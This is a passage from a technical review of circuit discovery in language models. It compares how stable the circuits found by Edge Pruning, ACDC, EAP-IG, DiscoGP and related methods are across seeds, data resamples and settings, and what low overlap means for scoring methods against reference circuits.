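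Gaps also appear where errors are common, so rarity doesn't fully explain them. Gemma gets 38% of the training questions in ARC-Challenge wrong. An EAP-IG circuit with 1% of its edges gives the same answer as Gemma on 80.3% of the questions Gemma gets right and 54.4% of those it gets wrong. Narrow margins explain more of the difference on these science questions than on IOI. On ARC-Challenge, a circuit with 2% of Llama's edges agrees with Llama on 80.0% of the questions Llama gets right, but on only 46.7% of those with margins like those of the errors. It agrees on 54.9% of the questions Llama gets wrong, which is higher than on the correct answers with similar margins.

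### Masks trained with different seeds

Edge Pruning draws random mask values during training, so two runs on the same data can give different circuits. The usual measure of similarity is intersection over union, also called the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. Two 300-edge circuits that share 150 edges score 150/450, or 0.33. Two random circuits of that size in GPT-2 small would score about 0.005.

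*All Circuits Lead to Rome* ran several methods repeatedly on IOI in GPT-2 small. For the learned masks, it changed the seed between runs. ACDC has no seed, so the paper changed the order in which ACDC tests the heads within each layer and kept the threshold fixed.

| Method | Ablation | Average edges | Edges in every run | Edges in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning, KL divergence | counterfactual | 499 | 226 | 787 |
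| Edge Pruning, cross-entropy | counterfactual | 320 | 35 | 644 |
| ACDC | counterfactual | 353 | 174 | 608 |
| ACDC | zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 |
| DiscoGP | zero | 987 | 20 | 6,560 |

With its usual KL loss, Edge Pruning seems about as stable as ACDC under counterfactual ablation. The edges found in every run make up 45% of an average Edge Pruning circuit and 49% of an average ACDC circuit. The lowest overlap between any two Edge Pruning circuits is 0.340 with the KL loss and 0.064 with cross-entropy, although the cross-entropy circuits are slightly more accurate. The KL loss requires a circuit to match the model's full output distribution, which is stricter than getting the right answer, so fewer circuits satisfy it.

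DiscoGP, the mask-based method with a straight-through estimator, uses a task loss and zero ablation, both of which seem to reduce overlap. In one comparison, the circuits from two seeds were both 100% accurate, with an overlap of 0.185. When the researchers added a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits, they got two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that were still 100% accurate but shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 0.041. They call this close to chance, although random circuits of those sizes would share about 46 edges.

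All the DiscoGP runs have only 20 edges in common, partly because that row covers 20 runs. If 100 edges were important and each run found each of them 90% of the time, only about 12 would appear in all 20 runs. The total number of edges used is more informative. Twenty random circuits of this size would together use about 15,000 edges. The DiscoGP circuits used 6,560, so they draw on a limited part of the model even though they vary a great deal.

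Different edges could still connect the same nodes. The two circuits with an edge overlap of 0.041 have a node overlap of 0.64. But each circuit includes around 70% of all nodes, and two random selections of that size would have an overlap of about 0.54.

### Stability of attribution scores

EAP and EAP-IG involve no random training, so the same sentences always give the same scores. The circuits can still change if the sentences change. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, changing only the names in the IOI sentences changed EAP's circuits.

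Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the agreement between EAP-IG circuits from different runs. They created 100 versions of each data set by bootstrapping (drawing examples at random, with repeats allowed). On IOI in GPT-2 small, the average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.67. It was 0.88 when they generated new data sets and 0.89 when they paraphrased the prompts. Bootstrapping leaves out about 37% of the original examples and repeats others, which may be why it caused more variation.

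They tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap of 0.8 under bootstrapping before calling a circuit stable. EAP-IG falls short of that on IOI in GPT-2 small, and in Llama-3.2-1B its overlap is only 0.39. The Llama figure may be low partly because the circuits are small. In the instruction-tuned version of that model, the IOI circuits they list have between 3 and 12 edges, and two six-edge circuits that differ by a single edge have an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71, which is already below 0.8.

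EAP-IG's 0.67 and Edge Pruning's 0.340 aren't directly comparable, because the first is an average over resampled data and the second is the lowest value over seeds. A fair test would resample the data for both methods and train several masks on each sample, to separate the effect of the data from that of the seed.

Some of the instability comes from the way attribution methods calculate scores. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an activation. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) propose CEAP, which multiplies each gradient by the activation's change over that step, then adds the results. CEAP's circuits overlapped across resamples of the data at least as much as EAP-IG's did, with similar faithfulness.

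Wu and colleagues also found that the template can change the circuit. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits for individual sentences formed two groups by template, with almost no overlap between them. Averaging scores over both templates would combine two different circuits, and a better scoring method would not fix this.

The analyst's settings can matter more than the choice of sentences. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran attribution methods on IOI in GPT-2 small with thousands of combinations of settings taken from published code. For the 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit, the median overlap between two circuits was 0.04. The overlap was low partly because the circuits varied in size, from 10 to 10,000 edges. A 10-edge circuit entirely inside a 200-edge one has an overlap of 0.05 with it.

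Mahale also turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers. These statements differed in 73% of pairs. Fixing the sample of sentences barely changed that figure, while fixing the metric used to evaluate circuits lowered it to 59%. Even among circuits of the same size, the layers differed in 27% of pairs. None of these runs used a learned mask, so they don't show whether masks would be more consistent across settings.

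### Different circuits and different mechanisms

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* concludes that a model has many distinct mechanisms for the same task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* interprets low overlap between circuits differently. Its 75 ACDC circuits for copying a sequence differed in their edges, even between repeated runs on words from the same frequency band. But edges found only for one band also helped on the others. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The circuits also still worked when the researchers swapped internal activations between bands. They conclude that ACDC had found different subsets of the same mechanism.

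To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Direct ablations confirmed that the rules used different components in six of these models, and the tests detected the difference in those six. This makes their conclusion more convincing for the copying task, but IOI could be different. Mahale found almost no functional agreement between attribution circuits on IOI, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 means no more agreement than chance.

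Some results in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* also point to a shared core. The researchers intersected DiscoGP's circuits to get one with 11 edges and over 90% accuracy, then reduced it to three edges with 86.7% accuracy. When they prohibited those three edges, DiscoGP could no longer find a circuit with over 80% accuracy on IOI as a whole. It could still find one for each order of the names when they searched the two orders separately, so the core can be replaced within each order.

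The three-edge circuit also shows that accuracy can reveal little about a mechanism. It runs from the input through the first MLP to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, a Negative Name Mover, and then to the output. With its query and key inputs set to zero, the head probably attends equally to all positions. The repeated name would then count twice, so the head would lower that name's logit more than the other's. If so, the circuit gets the right answer from a head that usually has the opposite effect in the full model.

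The accuracy test was also easier than it might seem, because the researchers removed every IOI sentence that GPT-2 small got wrong. Two circuits could therefore both score 100% but behave quite differently on the sentences the model gets wrong. Measuring how often each circuit reproduces the model's errors would help distinguish them, just as the KL loss allows fewer alternatives than cross-entropy does.

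The paper also includes a proof that such alternatives exist. There are so many possible circuits that some pairs must have nearly the same effect on the output even though they share few edges. However, the proof assumes that each circuit's output stays close to the full model's, which is what needs to be proved. Without that assumption, two circuits could have the same output and both be useless. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof.

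### What this means for overlap with a reference

If several circuits are equally good, a method can score badly just for finding a different one from the reference. The two least similar Edge Pruning circuits trained with the KL loss have an overlap of 0.340, so they share about 253 edges if each has about 499. If one were the reference, the other would miss about half of the reference's edges, and about half of its own edges would count as false positives. Plotting this result as a single point on the ROC plot and joining it to the corners with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.75. Differences of 0.05 between methods, like those in the original ACDC comparison, are hard to interpret when two runs of the same method can disagree this much.

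The objection applies most to hand-found circuits in ordinary language models, where nobody has ruled out other circuits. It applies least to Tracr models, because edges outside the compiled circuit have no effect under zero ablation and so can't form a second circuit. InterpBench models fall in between, because their training discourages spare components from affecting the output but doesn't fully prevent it.

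*All Circuits Lead to Rome* extends the criticism to MIB, arguing that rewarding small circuits assumes a unique core. This argument is less convincing for CMD and CPR, which measure behaviour, so two different circuits can both score well. It does apply to MIB's AUROC on the small IOI transformer, because that score compares a circuit's edges with a single reference.

Repeated runs could make overlap scores more useful. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends keeping the edges that appear in most runs. For masks, the frequency of each edge across seeds would also provide a ranking, which a single mask lacks. If two edges can substitute for each other and each run keeps one at random, both would appear in about half the runs and rank about equally. The drawback is the time required. Bhaskar and colleagues measured 46 minutes for one Edge Pruning run on GPT-2 small, so ten seeds would take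 almost eight hours.
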